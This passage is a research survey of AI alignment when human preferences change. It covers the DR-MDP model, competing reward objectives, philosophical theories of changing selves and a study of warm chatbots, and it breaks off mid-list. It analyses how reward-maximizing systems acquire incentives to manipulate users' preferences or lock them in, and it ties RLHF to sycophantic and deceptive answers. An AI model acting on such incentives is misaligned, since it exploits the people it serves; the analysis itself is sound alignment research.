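One-shot elicitation can include questions about context as well as bare comparisons. A developer could ask which answer the person would want at work and which at leisure, which would take a few minutes and distinguish between two of the explanations for the 70%. The person's replies would be predictions, and people predict their own preferences imperfectly, as hungry office workers did when choosing snacks for the following week. But an imperfect prediction about leisure is still much more useful than no information about it.

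Asking people to choose from sets of different sizes can also help. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) proves that, in its model of choice, a researcher who sees how people choose from sets of two and three options can work out their underlying preference and predict their choices from larger sets. The proof holds only if people choose in the way the model describes.

*Active learning* uses earlier answers to choose the most informative next question. According to *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), it can reduce the comparisons needed for K responses from around K² log K to around K log K. With 50 responses, a sorting method needs roughly 280 comparisons, while randomly drawn pairs need about 9,400 on average to cover every pair at least once. The reduction depends on reliable answers without circular preferences, because the method infers the results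 of many comparisons instead of collecting them.

In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated people whose preferences became simpler, became more complex or changed completely after the first few questions. With few features to consider, one of the two active learning methods recovered quickly and beat random questions in all three cases. With many features and a drastic change, both methods did no better than random questions, or did worse, because they had relied on answers that no longer applied. The active methods also lost their advantage when the researchers fitted a very different kind of decision rule from the one the simulated people used. Active learning is therefore a good way to save time when someone's preferences are fairly stable, but it does not protect against instability.

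A developer could also ask for general principles, or for instructions about future changes of mind. Ludwig and colleagues discuss the Save More Tomorrow programme, in which employees met an adviser and could commit part of their future pay rises to retirement savings. Of those who met the adviser, 28% raised their savings immediately and 56% arranged to start at their next pay rise. In one conversation, the second group gave an instruction that would suit their circumstances after the rise.

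The instruction worked because everyone could foresee a pay rise and say in advance what should happen then. A person can't write an equally specific instruction for a change they don't expect. They could say, "If I change my mind after thinking it over, follow my new view." This would settle which preference the system should serve, but the developer would have to observe the person again to learn the new view.

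### Imposing rationality axioms

In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) propose relying less on observed choices. They argue that people are reasonably good at stating axioms of rationality but bad at following them, so developers should align AI systems to explicit axioms where they can. They also point out that many errors in preference data do not shrink as the dataset grows, including errors from unrepresentative samples, missing variables and people's tendency to pick the first or last option.

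Axioms can expose mistakes in people's preferences. Transitivity, for example, rules out circular preferences, so someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A must give up at least one of these preferences, although the axiom does not determine which. But people can want short answers at work and long ones at leisure, or want something different next month, without violating transitivity. A stronger axiom could forbid preferences from varying with the setting, but it would forbid this even when people have good reasons for it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also deny that rational people need a single coherent ranking across their whole lives.

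Rodemann and colleagues include written principles in their proposal, such as the guidelines for helpfulness and harmlessness in Constitutional AI. These principles have more content than transitivity and can settle some questions, such as whether to help someone build a weapon, without any preference data. They are less useful for matters of taste. Answers should suit the reader's situation, for example, but a system that follows this principle still needs to know the situation.

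### How strong a claim survives

The argument holds for the dataset it describes, a single round of forced choices with no record of context. Developers cannot determine from such data what a person will choose when their circumstances change, even if they collect more of it. The argument does not show that one session is always inadequate. One session may be enough for a narrow task over a short period, and a well-designed one can reveal when a person is indifferent between options and whether their preferences depend on any setting the developer thinks to ask about.

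Unforeseen change is the part of the problem that no single session can solve. How much it matters depends on how often people's preferences change and how much harm a mistake does. The evidence on how often they change is limited, but the harm clearly varies. A user who gets an overly long answer can ask for a shorter one, but a patient who misses out on a kidney because of an outdated rule cannot easily reverse the decision.

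Asking repeatedly would reveal more changes in preferences, but choices alone might not explain those changes. Keswani and colleagues consider this a basic limit of learning from choices. Even if a developer knew that someone wanted short answers in May and long ones in June, and knew why, they would still have to decide whether the June preference should replace the May one.

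## Which of a person's changing preferences should count

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) illustrates the choice between earlier and later preferences with a woman named Alice. Because she has health problems, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any request she later makes for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and order her some fast food. She has stated both preferences plainly, so the assistant has nothing more to find out. It must either override the person giving the order or break an instruction she wrote for this situation.

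The assistant may also have caused the change. Suppose the developer trained it to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up happy with her fast food and approves of what the assistant did, although this outcome would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

The same question comes up in less dramatic settings, such as when deciding whether to use people's earlier or later answers about kidney patients. When people's preferences have not yet settled, Keswani and colleagues suggest asking them more questions and aligning the system with the preferences they eventually form. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) describes a similar dilemma for AI companions, which could cater to what a user wants now or challenge it for the sake of the user's later well-being.

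### A model in which the person can change

Engineers often model a system that acts step by step as a *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a rule T that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward R(s, a, s′) for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. The aim is to find the *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. The reward function R stays the same throughout.

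The *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process* (DR-MDP) that Carroll and colleagues propose adds the person to the model:

⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

Θ is the set of mental states the person could be in. Each mental state θ covers everything that affects the person's judgments, including beliefs, moods and preferences. The rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) now gives the joint probability of the next state of the world and the person's next mental state, so an action can change what the person wants. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, which gives how the person would rate any step when in that mental state.

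A person in one mental state can rate steps that happen while they are in another. For example, Alice has a view on Monday about what the assistant should do on Friday, when she will be craving a burger, and she has a different view when Friday comes. A policy is best for a mental state θ if it earns the highest expected total reward when R_θ scores every step. A DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best for every θ that the person could reach.

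In the main example, an AI system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one. It can also do nothing, which returns him to his natural state or leaves him there. Bob scores each step as follows:

| | System shows conspiracies | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

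Natural Bob never wants to see conspiracy theories, even when he has become a conspiracy theorist, while influenced Bob always wants to see them, even when he has gone back to normal. No policy is best for both, so the problem is normatively ambiguous. In the model, the system already has all of Bob's scores and an exact description of how he changes, so better preference elicitation wouldn't remove the ambiguity.

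### Adding the mental state to the system's state

Someone might reply that Bob's state of mind is just another fact about the world. The developer could include it in s and write a single reward function that depends on it, much as a reward model can take context as an input.

The reward for a step would then be R(s, θ, a, s′, θ′). The difficulty returns at the step that changes Bob, which natural Bob rates at −100 and the conspiracy theorist he becomes rates at +100. The developer has to enter one number. The obvious choice is the rating Bob gives at the start of the step, but this means deciding that his preferences at each moment should govern that moment, and it ignores natural Bob's opinion of everything that happens after the change.

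Carroll and colleagues prove that any rule for scoring a whole history can be expressed as an ordinary Markov decision process by storing the history in the state and giving the entire reward at the end. The standard framework can therefore implement any choice of which preferences count, but the developer has to make that choice.

The scores don't settle which preferences should count either. In a second example, Diana is tired, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which energises her, or leave her alone, which leaves her tired. Tired Diana gives −100 to a nudge and 10 to being left alone. Energised Diana gives 100 to a nudge and −100 to being left alone. The scores and the effects of the actions are the same as in Bob's case. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but would not want anyone to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, yet a general formula that uses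 only the scores must treat the two cases alike.

A critic could say that the description is incomplete and a developer should add whatever makes Bob's case different from Diana's. Carroll and colleagues answer that eliciting and writing down everything that matters to such judgments would be very hard in practice. A developer could easily write one rule for Bob and another for Diana, but a general-purpose assistant will face many situations that nobody wrote a rule for.

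### Judging each moment by current preferences

Suppose the developer does let Bob's preferences at each moment govern that moment, an objective called *real-time reward*. The best policy then depends on the *planning horizon*, the number of steps over which the system adds up rewards. Starting from Bob's natural state, the totals are:

| Planning horizon | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracies |
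|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 4 steps | 40 | 200 |

Natural Bob scores the first conspiracy theory −100, but seeing it changes his preferences, so he scores every later one +100. With a horizon of three steps or more, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning pursue a similar objective, since they add up clicks and other engagement, and each click reflects what the user wanted at that moment.

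A defender of real-time reward could accept this result. If the scores are right, Bob gains 100 at every step for a single loss of 100, and if he had minded the change more, he would have given it a larger penalty. Natural Bob could make the penalty grow with the number of steps, so that it always outweighed the gains. But influenced Bob could then raise his own scores, and natural Bob his penalty, without end. The defence also assumes that a point on Bob's scale is worth the same before and after the change, which nothing in the model establishes.

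Maximizing real-time reward can override even a preference that a person always holds. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person rates being left alone 5 and being influenced 0. After being influenced, they rate the two 25 and 20, so they still prefer to be left alone. Yet over three steps, leaving them alone earns 15, while influencing them twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The researchers think the system should respect the fact that the person would reject the influence in either state, though one could argue that the influenced person is happier and that the system is right to bring this about.

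These objections apply only if the system can change what people want. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) also scores each round by the person's preferences in that round, but its model fixes the whole sequence of preferences before the first round. An assistant in this model gains nothing by trying to change the person's preferences, so real-time reward is much easier to defend. A developer who uses such a model for a chatbot has to be confident that the chatbot won't affect its users' preferences.

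### Judging everything by initial preferences

One-shot elicitation leads to a different objective, *initial reward*. A developer might learn a reward model from someone's answers and then train a system to maximise that reward over a long interaction. Every later step is then scored using θ_0, the person's mental state when they answered. This seems safe because any new preferences the system creates are never used to score it. If Bob answers in his natural state, it is safe, and the best policy is to leave him alone.

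If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he answers, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracies. If he returns to his natural state by chance and no longer wants them, the system will show him more and change him back. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. In a more realistic example, Charlie uses a therapy chatbot and approves of some unhealthy patterns of thought when the developer learns his preferences. The chatbot is likely to encourage these patterns, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

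Asking Charlie again every few months may not help, because the chatbot has had months to reinforce the preferences he started with. He may sincerely repeat his original answers, which would look like evidence that his preferences are stable.

Optimizing initial reward can also lead an AI to move people away from the preferences they started with. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does not pursue it, although an AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he becomes a poet, he hates it and rates each further step at −10. The assistant continues to encourage him because it still scores each step by the preferences he had at the start. The best policy under this objective would be the same even if his misery were a thousand times worse, since his later ratings are not counted.

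An AI optimizing real-time reward would leave the reluctant poet alone, and one optimizing initial reward would leave natural Bob alone, but each objective fails in the other case.

### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in total. In the table, r_t(θ) is the score the person would give step t if they were in mental state θ. The symbol θ_t is the person's actual mental state at step t, H is the number of steps, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. The first seven formulas show the quantity whose expected value the system maximises.

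| Objective | Formula | Motivation | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ_t r_t(θ_t) | The person living through a moment should judge it | Makes Bob a conspiracy theorist if the horizon is at least three steps |
| Final reward | Σ_t r_t(θ_H) | People often judge better in hindsight | Makes Bob a conspiracy theorist even with a horizon of one step |
| Initial reward | Σ_t r_t(θ_0) | The system should gain nothing from changing the judge | Locks in early preferences and makes the poet miserable |
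| Natural shifts reward | Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ under π_noop) · r_t(θ) | People should be free to develop as they would without AI | Still makes the poet miserable, and can't aim for preferences better than those he would have had anyway |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ_t r_t(θ_t), using only policies that leave the person's development as it would be under π_noop | Real-time reward is reasonable once influence is impossible | Allows only inaction in most of the examples |
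| Myopic reward | r_t(θ_t) for the next step only | A system that ignores the future won't scheme to change it | Can still favour influence that pays at once, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | Σ_t r_t(θ*) for one chosen θ* | Some states of mind are better judges than others | Someone has to choose θ*, and the system may still push the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | At least as good as π_noop for every θ, and not improvable for one θ without loss to another | Nobody the person might become should be worse off | Often allows only inaction |

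Final reward fails so quickly because it uses the rating Bob gives after his preferences have changed. If the system shows him one conspiracy theory, the new Bob rates that choice 100. If it does nothing, Bob keeps his natural preferences and rates doing nothing at 10. Annotators who compare chatbot answers also judge after reading, when an answer may already have flattered or misled them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may be why RLHF sometimes produces sycophantic or deceptive answers.

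These objectives only loosely match real training methods. Standard RLHF resembles final reward if each token counts as a step, and myopic reward if each reply does. Both comparisons also require the training data to show what state of mind each person was in when they gave feedback. Otherwise the reward model blends judgments made in different states of mind, and the system optimizes a privileged reward that nobody chose.

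Privileged reward would work well if a developer could identify the right θ*. One candidate is what the person would want if they knew more and thought faster, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 for humanity as a whole. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could learn such preferences. A developer would have to either infer them from people's ordinary answers, which requires a correct model of every human bias, or question people who are in an ideal state of mind.

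Constrained real-time reward avoids harmful influence by forbidding all influence. This might suit a search tool, but it makes less sense for a tutor or a therapy chatbot, which people use because they want to change.

### Shorter and longer planning horizons

Carroll and colleagues say a policy influences a person if it changes the probabilities of the mental states the person passes through, compared with doing nothing. An objective creates an *incentive to influence* if every policy that is best under that objective influences the person. This definition includes influence that is a side effect. A system can have this incentive even if its training doesn't account for the fact that the person's preferences can change.

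Some researchers have proposed keeping AI systems short-sighted so that they don't learn to change people for later gain. With a horizon of two steps, a system that maximizes real-time reward doesn't influence Bob. A short horizon rules out influence that takes longer than the horizon to carry out, and it leaves less time for the benefits of influence to outweigh its drawbacks.

A long horizon can make an incentive to influence the person unavoidable. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a class of DR-MDPs in which the person has two possible mental states and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the average real-time reward per step is higher after the change than the best average available without it, every sufficiently long horizon creates this incentive.

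But optimizing over a short horizon can also miss the harms of influence. Clickbait headlines get clicks but make users trust the recommendations less over time. A recommender optimized only for the next click will choose clickbait, which a longer horizon would discourage. This was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

Another example shows both effects. The system chooses at the start whether to influence the person, and has to stick with that choice. Doing nothing earns 1 point per step. Influencing the person loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on.

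| Planning horizon | Do nothing | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 2 | −20 |
| 5 steps | 5 | 4 |
| 6 steps | 6 | 10 |
| 15 steps | 15 | 19 |
| 16 steps | 16 | 15 |

Influence is the better policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so a developer who knew these numbers could pick a horizon outside that range. In practice, a system can influence people in many ways, each with its own range. A horizon long enough to discourage clickbait might be long enough for the system to learn to get users addicted.

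It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose one video at a time by predicting how long the user would keep watching in that session, so its predictions depended on videos it had yet to recommend. Carroll and colleagues argue that if a developer repeatedly retrains such a predictor on the system's own results, and the predictions are accurate enough, the system converges on the policy that long-range planning would produce. A system that seems short-sighted could therefore have the same incentives as one that plans far ahead.

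### Giving every possible self a veto

Instead of picking one judge, a developer could require every self to approve, where a self is the person in one of their possible mental states. Under the condition that Carroll and colleagues call *unambiguous desirability*, a policy π is acceptable only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ

Here EU_θ(π) is the expected total score of π when the person judges every step from θ. Among the policies that meet this condition, ParetoUD selects one that cannot be made better for one self without making it worse for another. Each self compares only its own totals, so the method doesn't need to assume that a point means the same to natural Bob as to influenced Bob.

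The rule works well for Taylor, who cannot decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but they and the undecided Taylor all agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome. The system may therefore encourage either career. Taylor's case is a counterexample to Kanwal and Tran's claim that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD. Inaction always passes the veto, since it is as good as itself, but it fails ParetoUD here because every self prefers either career to it.

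Kanwal and Tran have a stronger case when they say that the rule would often recommend inaction. Natural Bob vetoes any policy that ever shows him conspiracies. Tired Diana has the same scores, so she vetoes every nudge. Selves that only manipulation could produce also get a veto. If the system could turn Taylor into someone who loved being stuck, that self would veto both careers. A more capable system can produce more selves, each with a veto, so it can end up with fewer permitted actions.

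The rule also depends on what counts as inaction, which is unclear for a recommender because it has to show its users something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, but they admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

Kanwal and Tran propose allowing influence within limits. Their system would maximise an estimate of the person's well-being over the whole interaction, subject to several constraints, including *reflective endorsement*, which caps how dissatisfied the person may be when they look back from their final mental state. On its own, this constraint has the same weakness as final reward, because Bob the conspiracy theorist looks back with approval. The proposal therefore relies heavily on a separate limit on manipulation, which requires a criterion for acceptable influence.

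### Parfit on earlier and later selves

Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, argues that being the same person over time consists in physical and psychological connections, such as memories and intentions, which can be stronger or weaker. On his view, when these connections are weak, it can make sense to speak of an earlier and a later self, and the earlier self's commitments bind the later one less.

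One of Parfit's examples closely resembles Alice's case. A young Russian socialist expects to inherit large estates and wants to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He asks her to promise never to revoke it, even if he begs her to. In middle age, he asks her to revoke it. His wife may reasonably feel that she made her promise to the young man, and that the older man cannot release her from it.

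Alice's assistant is in the wife's position, but the theory gives it little help, because the Alice who wants fast food is probably only weeks or months older than the Alice who forbade it. They share nearly all their memories, plans and traits, so on Parfit's view they are hardly different selves. The theory also implies, awkwardly, that if weaker connections make earlier commitments less binding, an AI system that changed Alice drastically would have a better excuse for ignoring her original instruction than one that changed her only a little.

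### Hedden on the person at a single time

Hedden goes further in *Time-Slice Rationality*. He argues that when we judge whether someone is rational, the relation between that person at two different times is not importantly different from the relation between two people. A person's past or future attitudes play no special role in what rationality requires of them now. On this view, Alice isn't irrational merely because she wants something today that she ruled out last month.

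Critics object that people need to stay committed to plans. A review of Hedden's book *Reasons without Persons* gives the example of finishing a degree, which takes years and seems to require a stable intention to study a particular subject. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that at least one requirement spans time, namely that people fill in the details of plans they have only partly made. Eating healthily is also a plan of this kind, and it fails if Alice decides afresh at every meal and chooses fast food each time.

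Hedden's view also does not settle how the assistant should treat Alice, because it is about what Alice herself should do. If last month's Alice and today's Alice relate to each other as two people do, the assistant has conflicting instructions from two people who share one body. Today's Alice will enjoy the burger, but a later Alice will have the heart trouble, and Hedden's view does not determine which of them the assistant should serve.

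### Pettigrew's weighted average

Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, gives every self a say. Pettigrew wrote the book after a long time deciding whether to adopt a child, and argues that someone facing such a choice should think of themselves as a collective of selves with different values. The collective's utility for an outcome x is a weighted average of the utilities of its members:

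U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x)

A project summary from the University of Bristol compares combining a person's changing preferences with combining climate scientists' judgments about future sea levels. The hard part is deciding how much weight to give each preference.

In Bob's case, the weights determine which action is better. Let w be the weight on natural Bob and 1 − w the weight on influenced Bob. Each step of doing nothing is worth 10w − 100(1 − w), and each step of showing conspiracies is worth −100w + 100(1 − w). Doing nothing is better only if w is more than 200/310, or about 65%. With equal weights, the system should turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because showing conspiracies scores 0 per step and doing nothing scores −45. If influenced Bob's scores were ten times larger, doing nothing would be better only if natural Bob had more than about 95% of the weight. The method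 therefore needs a common scale for the two selves' scores as well as a way to choose the weights.

Carroll and colleagues consider the approach a significant step forward but raise two objections. First, if the person sets new weights at every decision, even reasonable weights may lead to plans the person later abandons. Second, weights and utilities may not be separate. Natural Bob's score of −100 may already reflect how much he cares about the pleasure he would later take in conspiracy theories, in which case the weighted average counts this pleasure twice.

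Having an AI system make the choice adds another difficulty. Someone who decides to adopt a child is choosing which future self to become and will live with the result, whereas an AI system chooses on someone else's behalf and may be able to create the self whose preferences it then counts. If influenced Bob's preferences get any weight, the system can be credited with satisfying preferences that only its own actions could produce. Giving them no weight means someone has already judged them illegitimate, and that judgment affects the outcome more than the averaging does.

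*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) uses Pettigrew's theory to criticise personalised assistants. An assistant that learns only from a person's history and holds them to it gives all the weight to their past selves and none to their future ones. It may therefore keep people from experiences that would have helped them grow. In the paper's model, stronger anchoring to historical preferences made the population worse off, and the paper suggests that faster updating could undo part of the damage. Even an assistant that updated instantly, though, would reflect only what the person wants now and give no weight to what they will want next year.

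Weights could still serve as a rough rule. In discussing how to combine different people's preferences, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn against confusing the rule a system uses with the standard that makes an outcome right. The same distinction applies to one person over time. A developer could give Alice's original instruction extra weight because doing so tends to work well, without claiming that the weighted average measures what is good for her. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic for a similar reason, since people generally help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves. A friend of Alice's would probably order her the occasional burger but object if she started asking for one every night.

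## Legitimate and illegitimate preference change

Bob's and Diana's cases have the same scores, so the moral difference between them seems to lie in how the new preferences arose or where they lead. A preference change is *legitimate* if, by some stated criterion, an AI system ought to respect it. Nora Ammann's *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. A system that steers the music student back to familiar songs may therefore be wrongly preventing a legitimate change, even if it creates no new preference.

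Researchers and philosophers have suggested several tests of legitimacy, which are easiest to compare by applying them to the same cases. In the first, a pupil who would rather play football has to take music lessons at school and grows up loving Schubert. The second is the stressed student who becomes addicted to cigarettes, and the third is Jayamma, the brick carrier who accepted lower pay than the men. Most people would accept the pupil's change and reject the smoker's. Jayamma's case is disputed, but a test is probably incomplete if her acceptance of lower pay passes it without further question.

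| Test | Music lessons | Smoking | Jayamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| The earlier self would approve | Fails | Fails | Unclear if she never wanted anything else |
| The later self approves | Passes | Fails only if the smoker regrets it | Passes |
| The person's preferences about their own preferences approve | Unclear if the pupil has none about music | Fails only if the smoker wishes not to crave cigarettes | Passes if she is glad to be content |
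| Nobody used deception or pressure | Fails, because the lessons are compulsory | Passes if nobody misled or pushed the student | Depends on whether unfair options count as pressure |
| The change came through reasons the person could assess | Passes in part | Fails | Depends on how she came to accept her situation |

### Approval before and after

A person's approval of a preference change before it happens works like consent. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) suggest that a recommender able to predict how an item would change a user's preferences could ask permission before showing it. They compare this to film classification, which warns viewers about a film's content in advance.

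Requiring consent gives the right answer about smoking, since the student never agreed to become addicted, but it would also rule out the music lessons and much else that schools do. A defender of this requirement could ask what the pupil would have agreed to if they had fully understood music. But as with Paul's example of parenthood, part of that understanding comes only with the change, so an adult has to decide on the pupil's behalf.

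Judging a preference change by whether the later self approves of it gives the right result for the music lessons, but it also legitimizes any change that produces its own approval. A contented smoker passes this test, as does Bob the conspiracy theorist. The test must also specify when to ask, because the same smoker may have no regrets at 25 and many at 60, after a diagnosis.

### Preferences about preferences

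Ashton and Franklin's main proposal is that AI systems should learn people's *meta-preferences*, meaning their preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone with a guilty pleasure might enjoy a film but wish they didn't. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them. A recommender that changed this person's taste would be helping them, while one that hid every mushroom recipe would keep them from changing a preference they don't want. Ashton and Franklin conclude that it isn't enough to know whether the recommender caused a change, because some users welcome the changes it causes.

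They also argue that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy, although a chronic illness might change that wish too. Alice, for example, still wants to be someone who eats well while she is ordering the burger.

The test works best for the smoker who wants to quit, because the smoker's own wish to quit is the reason for rejecting the craving. It gives no grounds for rejecting the craving of what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a willing addict, who wants the drug and is glad to want it. It also offers little guidance about a pupil who has no view on whether to like Schubert.

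Some philosophers would avoid these problems by using *idealised preferences*, the ones a person would have with full information and time to reflect. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) argues that this already relies on a meta-preference, because it assumes the person wants the preferences they form in calm reflection to take priority. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in emotional moments. The paper adds that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference, so a developer would still have to weigh one against the other, much as in Pettigrew's average.

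Ashton and Franklin concede that an AI system could influence the meta-preferences first. A chatbot might persuade the smoker that wanting to quit is joyless and puritanical, and the craving would then no longer conflict with the smoker's meta-preferences. Checking preferences one level higher would not help, since the system could influence those too.

### How the change came about

People also have preferences about how their preferences change. Someone might be happy to become a vegetarian by reading about farms but not through subliminal messages. Franklin and colleagues discuss the philosopher Ben Colburn's view that hidden influence undermines autonomy, because people who are unaware of it can't correctly understand why they want what they want. On this view, manipulation and induced addiction are unacceptable, while learning and deliberately shaping one's own character are fine.

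A ban on hidden influence would still miss a lot of manipulation. Ashton and Franklin side with philosophers who hold that people can be manipulated even when they know how the manipulation works, and a smoker may read the warning on every packet and keep smoking. A ban on all pressure would go too far, because it would stop teachers from setting compulsory work and giving marks. A test that allows schools but not cults has to separate acceptable from unacceptable pressure. The natural way is to ask whether the pressure serves the pupil's interests, which requires a view about what those interests are.

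Ammann also looks at the process. Suppose two people come to love jazz. One suspects it is worth appreciating and spends weeks listening closely, while the other joins a cult that instils the taste with drugs and psychological techniques. They end up with the same taste, so the problem with the cult must lie in how it produced that taste. Ammann suggests that legitimacy depends on how far the person directs the change and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. Similarly, in the kidney study it mattered whether participants had simplified their decisions because they were tired or because their views had become clearer.

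People have some control over a change in their preferences if they can assess the reasons for it, because they can reject a bad reason. Nicotine causes a craving without any reason that the smoker could assess. A pupil learning to appreciate Schubert is an intermediate case. At first they have to take the teacher's word that the music is worth the effort, but they can judge this better after each lesson.

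Ammann's hardest example is a person who becomes obsessed with jazz because a recommender system kept showing them videos about it. Nobody forced them, but they never set out to love jazz, and the platform may profit from compulsive viewing. Ammann considers this case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. Much of AI systems' influence on preferences is likely to be similarly hard to classify.

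The criterion would also forbid some good changes, such as pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful. Ammann accepts this because abandoning the criterion risks something worse. The criterion still needs an exception for people who give up control on purpose, such as a patient who asks a clinic not to let them leave during withdrawal.

Jayamma's case shows a different limit of the test. If she slowly stopped thinking about promotion, no reason was involved. But she might have concluded that the kiln would never promote a woman and that hoping for it only hurt. That would be a sound reason, and one she could assess. Her acceptance of never being promoted would then pass the test, because the fault is in her options rather than her reasoning.

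### Whether adapted preferences deserve respect

The political theorist Jon Elster discussed such cases in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster objected to defending a social arrangement because it gives people what they want, when the arrangement has shaped what they want. But he distinguished adaptation that happens without the person's awareness from *character planning*, in which someone deliberately learns to want what is possible. On his view, it matters whether Jayamma came to accept her situation unknowingly or by choice.

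Sen was more concerned with what we can infer from people's contentment. He cited a 1944 health survey near Calcutta, conducted the year after the Bengal famine began, in which far fewer widows than widowers reported poor health, although widows were a particularly deprived group. Allocating doctors according to these reports would have favored the widowers. Sen concluded that we should judge how people are doing by what they are able to do and be, and not only by how satisfied they feel.

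Nussbaum turned this into a list of central capabilities, such as bodily health and control over one's environment, that a society should secure for everyone whether or not they ask. People remain free not to use them. Someone with enough food may choose to fast, which is very different from starving. Jayamma should therefore have a real chance of promotion, but nobody has to make her want it.

This suggests that a preference can be poor evidence of how well someone is doing and still deserve respect as their own decision. Jayamma's acceptance of her wages does not justify them or entitle an AI assistant to make her decisions for her. The assistant could tell her about an employer that promotes women and leave the choice to her. It would still need some view about which options are worth mentioning, and Nussbaum's list is itself a moral position that people can reject.

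### Evidence that using AI changes what people want

Using an AI system can change what people want within a month. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to one of five versions of Llama 3.1 70B for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The versions ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. The researchers made them by adding or subtracting a *steering vector*, a pattern in the model's internal activity. They also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the model could remember earlier conversations.

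By the end, people who had talked to the warmer versions had a stronger wish for future AI companionship than those who had talked to the colder ones. The difference was 5.8 points on a 100-point scale, with a margin of error of about 2.6 points, after adjusting for their initial answers. Discussing personal matters instead of politics raised the wish by 7.5 points. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered again a month later. In that trial, the difference between the warm and cold versions was only 1.3 points, which could easily be due to chance.

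Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, the conversations must have caused the 5.8-point difference. It isn't clear how much of it comes from warm models attracting people and how much from cold ones putting them off. The measure also captures stated intention rather than behaviour. When participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI, 44% did, with no significant difference overall between the warmer and colder versions.

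Participants' wish for companionship increased even though the appeal of the warmer versions faded. People rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones after the first conversation but only 4 points more after the twentieth. A developer who asked only on the first day would have overestimated the later advantage almost threefold. The two groups found their models about equally helpful, and the warmer versions had no measurable effect on emotional or social health. Participants are therefore unlikely to have wanted more AI companionship simply because they had found that it did them good.

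Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction, in which people can want something more while liking it less. They classified 23% of participants as showing this pattern. They estimate that giving 23 people a warmer model instead of a colder one would lead one more person to show it. Their figures imply rates of roughly 25% with warmer models and 21% with colder ones, so most of the people who showed the pattern would probably have shown it with a colder model too.

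### Changed opinions and changed preferences

The experiment changed both people's opinions (what they believe) and their preferences (what they want). People who used the warmer versions moved 4.9 points towards believing that AI is actually conscious, and saw their own AI as 14.5 points closer to a friend than to a tool.

The new opinions may partly explain the new preference. Someone who comes to think that an AI has feelings might seek its company for that reason, and lose interest if they stopped believing it. Researchers could test this by correcting the belief and then asking again whether the person wants the AI's company.

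The distinction matters for legitimacy because beliefs can be false, so a developer can sometimes show that a model misled its users. The warmer versions simulated emotions and claimed to have had personal experiences. A wish for companionship that depended on people believing those claims would fail a test that forbids deception. If the wish came only from four weeks of friendly conversation, it would pass the test, and a developer would need to ask whether people were glad to have acquired it.

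### Constructive Alignment

If ordinary use changes what people want, developers can't avoid influence simply by not aiming for it. Kanwal and Tran, who presented Constructive Alignment at a workshop in January 2026, therefore propose that developers govern how preferences form. Their model resembles the DR-MDP, but it separates the person's preferences θ from their beliefs b and includes the structure of the interaction m, such as how the system frames options or asks for feedback:

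(x, θ, b) at step t + 1 ~ P(· | x, θ, b, a, m at step t)

Here x is the state of the world and a is the system's action. Besides reflective endorsement, the system has to satisfy four constraints:

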